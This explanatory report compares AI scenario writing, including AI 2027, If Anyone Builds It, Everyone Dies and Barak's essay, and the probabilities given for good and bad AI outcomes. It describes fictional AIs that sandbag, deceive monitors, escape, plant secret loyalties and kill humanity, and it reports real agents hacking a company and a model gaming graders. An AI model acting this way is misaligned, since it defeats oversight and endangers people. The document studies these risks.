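# Whether Current AI Scenarios Support Optimism or Pessimism

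## What counts as a scenario, a forecast, and a good or bad outcome

An AI scenario is a connected story of how artificial intelligence could develop, usually over a few years or decades. Researchers, company executives and policy institutes have written many of them since 2024. Some end in disaster, some in large gains in health and wealth, and some in slow and fairly ordinary change. Other people look at the same evidence and consider good and bad endings about equally likely.

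Four documents come up often in this debate. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes what powerful AI could do for medicine, poverty and democracy if things go right. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did.

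### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There are many other definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe eight in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. The least demanding require something like the ability to do "most economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's charter. The most demanding require AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

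Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the autumn of 2023. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the paper calls high-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which sounds like nearly the same thing, but their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. A forecast date for AGI is therefore of little use unless the forecaster defines the term.

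Superintelligence is AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. In many scenarios, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research faster still, and progress no longer depends on the supply of human experts. Grace and colleagues asked about a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the loop. People who expect an explosion reply that AI might overcome those shortages too, for instance by designing more efficient chips (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

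Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a person uses a system that works as designed to cause harm. Alignment is hardest when the system knows more than its supervisors. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that published a set of AI scenarios in 2025, considers alignment solved only when developers have a method that works even for systems so capable that people can no longer give them accurate feedback. An aligned system need not be benevolent, since it could be pursuing a dictator's aims.

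Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside one laboratory; when it reaches widely used products; and when it starts to affect productivity or employment. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

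### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026). That claim is at least arguable under the charter's wording, but it is plainly false under the survey's, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply. It is still false after the November releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18 November). Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5.2, collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), range from 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, down to 51.4% on AutomationBench, where another new Google model led with 53.9%.

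The unevenness also shows up in use. Noam Brown of OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agreed that the model solves extremely hard problems, but complained that it struggles to work out what the user wanted and pursues whatever an AI grader would mark highly. This is one heavy user's verdict, along with reactions he gathered, but it describes a small, present-day case of misalignment. In a later round-up, *AI #197*, he reports that the US government and eight technology companies have urged a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in codebreaking, and he warns that AI will gain abilities nobody had listed beforehand.

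Companies also run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes agents that do market research and negotiate with suppliers, and reports that about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. Demand has kept rising despite the hack. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), a study of its own business customers, found that weekly requests per active user to its most capable models grew 3.5 times between April and November, compared with 1.4 times for requests of all kinds.

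### Scenarios are not forecasts

A forecast gives a probability to a defined event by a defined date. Public debate often leaves out one of these definitions, and people in the field speak of their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, without specifying either the catastrophe or the deadline. The deadline can also shift within a single article. According to the opening summary of the L.A. Times article, Anthropic's safety researchers give more than a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade", but in the body one of them, Evan Hubinger, gives that figure for "the next decade". If he meant the next ten years, the two deadlines are about six years apart.

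If a forecast specifies an event and a date, one can check it once the date has passed. Forecasting tournaments do this to identify superforecasters, people with a measured record of high accuracy.

Unlike a forecast, a scenario need not come with a likelihood. CFG's researchers started with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and cut them to nine, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether a method for aligning very capable systems exists. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gave them 512 combinations. They removed the ones they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. They considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it because they wanted policymakers to think about each path and its decision points.

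The planners left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. They say they did so because futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers, not because the omitted ones were unlikely. That is a sensible way to plan, but the share of bad endings in such a set reflects the planners' interests and can't be read as a probability. Similarly, the level of detail in a single vivid story such as *AI 2027* does not by itself show how likely its ending is.

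Many of the figures in this debate are conditional forecasts, probabilities that assume something else happens first. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone builds AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Ignoring other causes, the unconditional probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. Two people who quote 20% and 12% may therefore hold the same view. The best-known survey question on good and bad outcomes is conditional because Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. A respondent who doubts that it ever will could give a high probability of a bad outcome and still think one is unlikely to happen.

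The condition can also be a policy. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI under two assumptions. They judged that 18 of the risks have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic result between 2025 and 2030 if the world carries on as usual, and that five do if companies and governments take pragmatic precautions. Predicting what will happen from these numbers also requires a view on which course the world will take. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts in this form, because a decision-maker can't learn from a bare 20% whether any action would change it.

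### A five-step scale of outcomes

The survey question about good and bad outcomes has a standard form, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces. Respondents spread 100% across five kinds of long-run impact on humanity:

- +2: extremely good, such as people everywhere coming to flourish far more, and fast
- +1: more good than bad
- 0: roughly neutral
- −1: more bad than good
- −2: extremely bad, such as the extinction of humanity

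Someone with no reason to favour any step could give each 20%, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. Most people do have reasons to favour some steps, but the outcomes they have in mind do not all belong on the step that a casual use of the word "doom" would suggest.

Human extinction belongs on the bottom step because the question lists it there. AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims hold lasting control over the world, is a broader category. People might die out under it, or live in some comfort without any say in their future. In separate questions, Grace and colleagues group extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. By that standard, most takeovers belong on the bottom step, though the placement of a gentle one is debatable.

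Permanent dictatorship doesn't require misaligned AI. A government whose AI does exactly what the rulers want could build surveillance and weapons that make the regime impossible to overthrow. An existential catastrophe usually means extinction or any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie class an unremovable totalitarian regime as an existential risk, alongside extinction, because humanity would never recover those prospects. But people survive under a dictatorship, so a reader who cares mainly about how people's lives go might rate a mild one −1.

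Grey and Segerie class mass unemployment as catastrophic, meaning that it could hurt about a tenth of the world's people, but also as recoverable. On the five-step scale, it could be −1 if a few owners keep the income that machines produce, or +1 if most people end up with more money and more free time. The question also covers the long run, so ten hard years followed by a prosperous century may still count as a good outcome. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, could look like mass unemployment for years and end on the bottom step without any takeover.

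Even the word "catastrophic" has no fixed threshold. The 272 experts worked with examples such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. Their probabilities are high partly because the threshold is low, so they are not comparable to estimates of human extinction.

### Likelihood, value and policy

Arguments about AI optimism often confuse three separate questions: how likely an outcome is, how good or bad it would be, and whether anyone should build the technology. The survey by Grace and colleagues has a similar problem. They asked respondents how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved, and 86% gave the spread of false information "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A respondent could have meant that it is very likely or that it would be very bad, and the answers don't show which.

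Two people can make the same forecast and reach opposite verdicts on it. Suppose both give AI a 90% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 10% chance of causing extinction. One uses the survey's numbers, +2 and −2, and gets an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. The other thinks extinction is a hundred times worse than flourishing is good, so she replaces −2 with −200 and gets 1.8 − 20 = −18.2. Both would still truthfully say that a good outcome is far more likely than a bad one.

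The verdict also doesn't settle what to do, because a decision compares courses of action. Someone who likes the bet might still want to wait ten years if waiting halved the risk, and someone who dislikes it might oppose a pause in one country because they expect a less careful developer elsewhere to take the lead. Whether a pause would lower the risk or only shift it elsewhere is a crux, forecasters' term for a factual question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. Sarma and colleagues add that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still disagree because they have different values or will accept different amounts of risk.

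About 68% of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but far fewer favoured faster progress. Asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally, 38% chose faster, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys' questions differ too much for the figures to show a trend, and none of these figures is a probability of disaster.

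## The case that bad outcomes are more likely

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* literally, and they think everyone would die even if nobody involved wanted that. Critics have disputed each step of their argument, and one who reviewed the book step by step estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone.

### Why superintelligence might kill everyone

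The argument starts from the claim that AI will not stall at roughly human ability. *The Problem* (2024), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute MIRI, points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can also often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, whereas evolution could not enlarge the human brain much without widening the birth canal. The paper also cites the board game Go, where programs went in about a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself, so it is a more favourable example than something like a vaccine trial. But even the reviewer gives only a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, so little of the disagreement is about whether AI will surpass human ability.

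The next claim is that engineers grow an AI instead of designing it. They write a training program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model's output scores well. No engineer chooses the individual numbers or knows what most of them do. A company can train the model on a written description of how it should behave, but it mostly has to judge the result by watching what the model does. On this view, developers can produce a capable mind without knowing what kind of mind it is.

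The reviewer replies that developers have tools no animal breeder has. They can put the same model in the same situation repeatedly, read the working notes it writes before answering, and look for internal patterns associated with lying. The reply is reasonable but limited, because the tools are new and a model could learn to leave signs of lying out of its notes.

If nobody can inspect what training has produced, a model's good behaviour in training doesn't show why it behaves well. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose makers train it to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, or it might equally come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of those preferences would produce a red barn during training, and the differences would show only later, when the AI was smarter and had more options. Their main precedent is evolution.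 Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, which produced drives such as a liking for sex. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, they kept the drive but had fewer children.

The reviewer finds the comparison with evolution weak. Evolution rewarded having children, never *wanting* as many as possible, and it couldn't plan ahead. Developers deliberately train for friendly behaviour in many settings, and they can punish any move towards seizing power more heavily than an ordinary mistake. The reviewer therefore gives a 70% chance that present methods, applied hard enough, avoid catastrophic misalignment. These differences matter, but the barn problem remains, because an AI that is kind and an AI that has learned that graders reward kindness get the same marks. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two training tends to produce.

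Training might leave an AI with a goal that nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly all such goals would be fatal to people, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more material and nobody able to interfere. Even an AI that hated no one and cared only about proving theorems would have a use for the land and power stations that people depend on. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they compare hopes for a friendly superintelligence to a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. People could write many stories that end that way, but the prediction would still be silly, because so many other outcomes are possible and nothing makes this one likely.

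The whale comparison depends heavily on the earlier claim about training. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a very specific outcome can happen if the dominant forces in the world are trying to bring it about, and AI companies say they are trying to build systems that are good for people. So the comparison works only if the companies can't steer AI toward that outcome. The fact that most possible goals are bad doesn't show that they can't, because training doesn't pick goals at random. The principle of indifference would treat every possible goal as equally likely, but it doesn't apply when there are plainly reasons to expect some goals over others. The reviewer adds that an AI needs something like an unbounded goal before conquering the Earth becomes useful, and few human ambitions are unbounded. A pessimist can answer that companies are working hard to build agents that pursue large, open-ended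 projects, which brings AI closer to having such goals.

The last step in the argument is that there is no second attempt. Engineers can normally learn from a rocket that blows up and build a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will get to do this with superintelligence, since the first serious failure would leave no one to learn from it. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but those systems can't overpower them, so practice never tests how a system behaves when it can. The reviewer illustrates the worry with a dog that is about to swallow a pill that will make it vastly smarter than any person. Its owner would be unwise to assume that it will keep behaving as well as it did for treats.

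The reviewer nevertheless expects AI to get smarter in stages, with its developers examining and adjusting it at each one. Before an AI could take over, it would also pass through a stage when it was willing to try but unable to succeed. A failed attempt, or a plot that testers uncovered, might frighten governments into a shutdown, much as Chernobyl turned countries against nuclear power. The reviewer gives this a 60% chance if alignment has failed. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful because the warning would come from a cruder system and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. After a terrorist attack that used AI, for instance, the big laboratories might call for limits on everyone else while continuing their own work.

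Multiplying the reviewer's estimates gives the 2.6%:

| What has to go wrong | Reviewer's probability |
|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Present training methods lead to catastrophic misalignment | 30% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| No near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

Each figure is the probability of that row if everything in the rows above it has already happened, so the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.026. The last row allows for the chance that an AI would need experiments too conspicuous to hide, or that no cheap technology could kill everyone.

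The result is sensitive to fairly modest changes. Setting the last four rows to 50%, 60%, 70% and 90% gives about 17%. The third row looks especially generous. If present methods had failed, alignment would probably be harder than people had hoped, and a 70% success rate for better methods would be hard to justify.

The reviewer's arithmetic is effective against near-certainty, though. Even if every step had a 90% chance of going wrong, all five would go wrong only 59% of the time. This assumes the steps are independent, which Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept. They think a fight with a superintelligence would be like a game of chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Nobody can say which move will lose the game, but everyone knows Stockfish will win. If they are right, several of the steps would go wrong together for the same reason. The reviewer answers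 that civilisations that conquered others had armies and the means to run experiments as well as intelligence.

The reviewer still thinks 2.6% is appallingly high, about the risk of dying on a drive with a ten-year-old at the wheel who has never driven before, and regards estimates anywhere from 10% to 75% as defensible.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject some readers' view that their whole argument comes from a gloomy temperament. They say they are keener than most people on nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids wiping itself out. Superintelligence worries them because, unlike other technologies, it could make plans and build more powerful versions of itself. They also object to people who hear hopeful and gloomy stories and settle on a middling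 probability without examining the arguments, though they add that even a 50% chance of disaster would justify drastic international action. Their views on other technologies are a fair answer to the charge of general gloom, but this adds no support for the steps of their argument.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of an AI named Sable that manipulates its training, escapes, and releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, reviews the ways AI could go badly. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and more on a series of improving systems inside believable institutions.

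Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it readable. Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the story depends on AI taking over AI research, on developers being unable to check what goals their training has produced, and on a race with China close enough to make any delay look dangerous.

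The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of models and uses each to speed up work on the next. In the table below, a speed of 3× means the company does three weeks' worth of research on algorithms in one week.

| Model | Date in the story | Research speed | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | early 2026 | 1.5× | often tells researchers what they want to hear |
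| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3× | mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4×, reaching 10× by June | honest only where someone can check |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50× | secretly works against the company |

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which China steals the AI model Agent-2 in February 2027 and stays a few months behind. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the staff can barely follow their work. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Tools that read its internal activity also detect frequent thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve the model. In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a new oversight committee that includes the government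 has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins over the company and the government through ordinary lobbying and very good advice; *AI 2027* deliberately does not give it the power to talk anyone into anything. A frightened China offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. By mid-2028 Agent-5 effectively runs the economy. People who lost their jobs are content with generous payments, and the public laughs at safety researchers whose predicted disasters never came. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own military to hand over control by citing the threat from the other. They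 eventually merge under a treaty they designed, and in 2030 the resulting AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two changed votes would switch the ending. *AI 2027* then has OpenBrain cut off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and bring in dozens of outside experts. When questioned separately, the copies tell contradictory lies, which is enough to get Agent-4 shut down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in plain English. It speeds up research only about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts and see which training methods produce which goals. The researchers use what they learn to build an aligned successor by January 2028.

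OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. It recovers because the President forces the trailing American companies to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The story then leads to a treaty with China and great prosperity, with people still in charge, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful AI. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later work, summarise the outcomes of *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

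*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, by asking what would most plausibly happen next, without a disaster planned in advance. The whole story was then discarded and written again the same way. The slowdown ending was written after the race ending, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. A note to the scenario explains that this ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad position.

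*AI 2027* puts no percentage on either of its endings. It calls the race ending the most plausible continuation and the slowdown ending the likeliest way for humans to stay in control from that branching point. It also concedes, in a passage quoted by *AI 202X*, an alternative scenario on the forum LessWrong, that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. Its single most likely year was 2027, but the median forecasts behind it were later, and it allows that the pace could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story. The race ending can be the most plausible one without catastrophe being more likely than not. According to the reviewer with the 2.6% estimate, Lifland and Alexander each put the risk at about one in three.

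MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one researcher's personal view, calls the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and complains of "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. The researcher argues that Agent-4 would foresee the committee's vote and escape or prepare a counter-threat beforehand. The researcher also argues that American and Chinese leaders would probably think of misalignment as a management problem, and that if either country went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. A defender could reply that Agent-4 is mainly good at AI research and might be much worse at office politics, and that the committee could cut the shared memory before Agent-4 heard about the decision. Even then, the slowdown ending needs several things to go right in a row.

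The MIRI researcher also criticises the story for running too smoothly. Real events such as wars, tariffs and new laws can slow AI far more than they can speed it up, so the median path should be slower than the single most plausible one. This affects the outcome because the researcher thinks humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without a disaster or a handover to AI. The AI 2027 team has also changed some of its assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it and departs from the slowdown ending's account of how the company shuts down Agent-4.

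Barak's objection is to Agent-4 itself. He says current models misbehave, but their failures are related to the task. A model may follow the letter of an instruction and miss its point, or break an obvious rule to finish, but it doesn't pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing another. He calls this "bounded misalignment", and it lets a developer use one AI to monitor another without worrying that they share a hidden agenda. He notes that an OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture after a chain of reasoning whose summary alone ran to 125 pages. Current models can therefore already carry out long plans, and he thinks they do so without scheming. The hack by OpenAI's agents partly fits his description, since it served the task they were working on, but it also shows how much harm a task-related failure can do.

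Barak accepts that scheming could still emerge as models improve and that testers will find it harder to detect. He expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI systems help build their successors, because an exact balance would be a strange coincidence. He is optimistic that it can shrink, given enough effort, but says this remains to be seen. *AI 2027* says its story would be considerably more hopeful if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English.

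The same team's pessimism is about the present course, which Larsen called a "really scary status quo" in Axios' *First look* (2026). In their later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity can stop the development of superintelligence. So the pessimists' predictions depend partly on whether they think governments will act.

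### Bad outcomes that need no hostile AI

Things could go badly even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, this incentive weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, for example, has less reason to fear its voters and more reason to please those companies, which can spend some of their income lobbying for rules that suit them. Culture could also drift away from people's interests as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch and come to shape what they want.

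People could lose control to AI without anyone choosing it. A company that keeps human managers loses business to a competitor that replaces them with AI, and a country that keeps a human army is at the same disadvantage against rivals that don't. The shift could also be hard to notice, because people might be getting richer the whole time. By the time they wanted to reverse it, they could have little bargaining power left.

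The best reply is that voters can protect themselves as long as they can vote. Barak thinks a permanent underclass could not last in a democracy, since few politicians in either American party strictly believe in free markets and voters in both parties dislike AI. Economic disruption on that scale would also come with enormous growth, so governments could afford to share the proceeds. This argument is persuasive for the first few years but less so later, because it assumes that democratic control will keep working, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that it will be lost.

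Barak himself worries that democracy could fail faster than that. A would-be dictator has always needed the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers, some of whom leak documents, resign or refuse. AIs in those jobs, if ordered to go after a government's opponents, would do none of these things unless someone had built them to. Legislatures and courts have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch, so they may not be able to keep up with it.

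*AI 2027* describes a further danger called "secret loyalties". A few people at an AI company could train a model to obey them while appearing to obey everyone else, then have it pass that loyalty to its successors. Once the military used those successors to control drones and robots, the plotters would have an army. *AI 2027* also suggests defences, such as training military AI to follow the law and giving every member of the oversight committee access to the logs of all conversations with the model.

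Another proposal is to give AI enough conscience to refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic has written something like this into the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. Barak thinks good character is worth having but would fail as the main defence. An AI inside a classified system can't talk to people outside it or read the news, so it may not know that an order is part of a coup. He also doesn't want machines deciding when to leak state secrets. He would rather give powerful AI to the legislators, judges and journalists whose job is to watch the government. That would help only if the government let them see what it was doing.

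Misuse by terrorists or criminals is the most familiar route to a bad outcome, and the case for pessimism about it depends heavily on the weapon. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Cheaper programming makes bugs easier to fix, and a hospital that could never afford a security team could have AI agents constantly monitoring its network. Attackers may still do better at first, because they often adopt new tools sooner. He is less sure about biological weapons, where lack of knowledge holds attackers back more than it does with nuclear or chemical ones. Because openly available models keep improving, he sees a company's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time for screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and producing vaccines quickly. Barak also fears that AI could shift power towards authoritarian states, above all China, and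 leave democracies under their influence.

Barak guesses that if things go badly, no single cause will be responsible. He calls this the "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which grew into something no government had intended. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, which slows the building of data centres and leaves companies short of computing power. The companies reserve what they have for their richest customers. Terrorists then carry out an attack with AI's help, and a panicked American government restricts new models to the laboratories and the security services. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary military lead and strikes while it can. Each step is believable, but Barak offers the story as an illustration and gives it no probability.

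Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that the years around and after 2030 will be very good for humanity. He opposes several remedies that others propose for the same dangers, including limiting the best models to governments and a few trusted companies, and reducing competition between AI developers. He is doubtful about a pause because research that makes AI safer can be hard to tell apart from research that makes it more capable, and because companies might race to grab customers while new training was on hold. But he wants a verified pause to remain an option.

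Barak says his opinions are his own, but his other employer, OpenAI, sells access to advanced AI and would lose money under many of the restrictions he criticises. His arguments still need answers, and at least one goes against OpenAI's interests, since he objects that a pause might protect today's leading companies from new competitors.

### Why pessimists add the routes together

A good future requires avoiding every one of several possible disasters. Suppose, for example, that AI takeover, seizure of power, misuse and gradual disempowerment are independent and each has a 16% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. A person could therefore think each disaster unlikely and still think there is an even chance of at least one.

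Besides the 2.6% for misaligned AI, the reviewer gives about an 8% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI in other ways in the near future. The total is a little over 10%, about four times the 2.6% that people would quote as the reviewer's p(doom).

Adding up the probabilities of these routes has limits. The routes are not independent, since better monitoring of AI systems would reduce several at once. Some also make others less likely, as when a dictator who controls the world's AI leaves less room for it to take over. A catch-all such as the hot mess overlaps with all the other routes, so giving it a separate probability can count the same disaster twice. The bad outcomes also differ in severity, and a total that combines human extinction with a cyberattack the world recovers from is hard to interpret.

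Because the risks overlap, their combined probability is smaller than the sum of their separate probabilities, but reducing one risk can increase another. Keeping powerful models away from the public makes it harder for terrorists to misuse them, but it also leaves the best AI with a small group of officials and executives, who are best placed to seize power. Releasing the models widely has the opposite effects. A pessimist who expects governments to reduce one risk may therefore have to raise the estimate for another.

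## The case that good outcomes are more likely

People who expect AI to go well usually believe both that its benefits would be very large and that disaster is unlikely. Some people believe only one of these. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a wonderful future if humanity gets past superintelligence, but they think it won't on the present course. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts the disaster without being hopeful. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls such end-of-the-world stories absurd, but says that AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks.

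Most of the famous optimistic essays about AI describe its benefits. Even if they are right about every benefit, they leave open how likely people are to enjoy them.

### How large the benefits could be

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei assumes that developers have kept AI under control. He starts from what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone on a task for days or weeks and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

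Amodei's main prediction is that such a system would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He argues that a fairly small number of inventions, such as mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, drive much of the progress in the field. A few researchers make most of them, often more than one each, and many could have come earlier. Biologists noticed CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If inventions come late because too few people can spot such connections, millions of AI researchers would make them sooner. He thinks the results could include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

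He gives several reasons for saying ten times rather than a thousand. Experiments have to wait for cells and mice to grow. Sometimes the data needed to answer a question don't exist, and thinking harder can't replace them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow change, and physical limits can't be avoided. He expects AI to work around many of these limits in time, for example by inventing better experiments. He says clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so it takes many patients to detect the effect. He contrasts them with a vaccine that plainly worked and got through in about nine months during the Covid pandemic.

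The CRISPR example suggests that other discoveries could have come sooner, but a single case doesn't show that there are hundreds of them. Amodei is also much less confident outside medicine. He hopes that poor countries could grow by 20% a year, which would make their economies about six times larger in a decade, but he is less sure that AI can overcome corruption and bad policy than that it can invent drugs. He also sees no reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy or peace, so democracies would have to work together to keep the lead.

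Amodei argues that medical gains are likely if powerful AI exists and people have its risks under control. A reader who is 90% sure of the gains if both conditions hold, but only 60% sure that both will hold, should put the chance of the gains at about 54%, not counting any that might come otherwise.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is relaxed about the path to superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had already begun, and he predicted AI systems that find new insights in 2026 and robots that do real work in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become extremely cheap in the 2030s. He thinks daily life would change less than people imagine, because they get used to each advance and expect the next one. In his view, old jobs would disappear, as most farm jobs did, and a richer world could afford new ways of sharing wealth.

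An OpenAI model refuted a geometry conjecture, which fits Altman's forecast for 2026. The result is little evidence about whether the change will be gentle, and a few months later OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Altman does say that developers have to solve alignment before they spread superintelligence widely. He presents this as the first step of a plan but gives little reason to expect that it will succeed.

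The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, describes two alternatives to a race for AGI in its *AI Pathways* scenarios (2025). In one, countries choose to build "tool AI", meaning capable systems that stay under human control and don't pursue broad goals by themselves. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an existing example. It has greatly sped up biology without anyone having to trust it with a goal, and programs like it could perhaps produce a fair share of the medical progress Amodei envisions.

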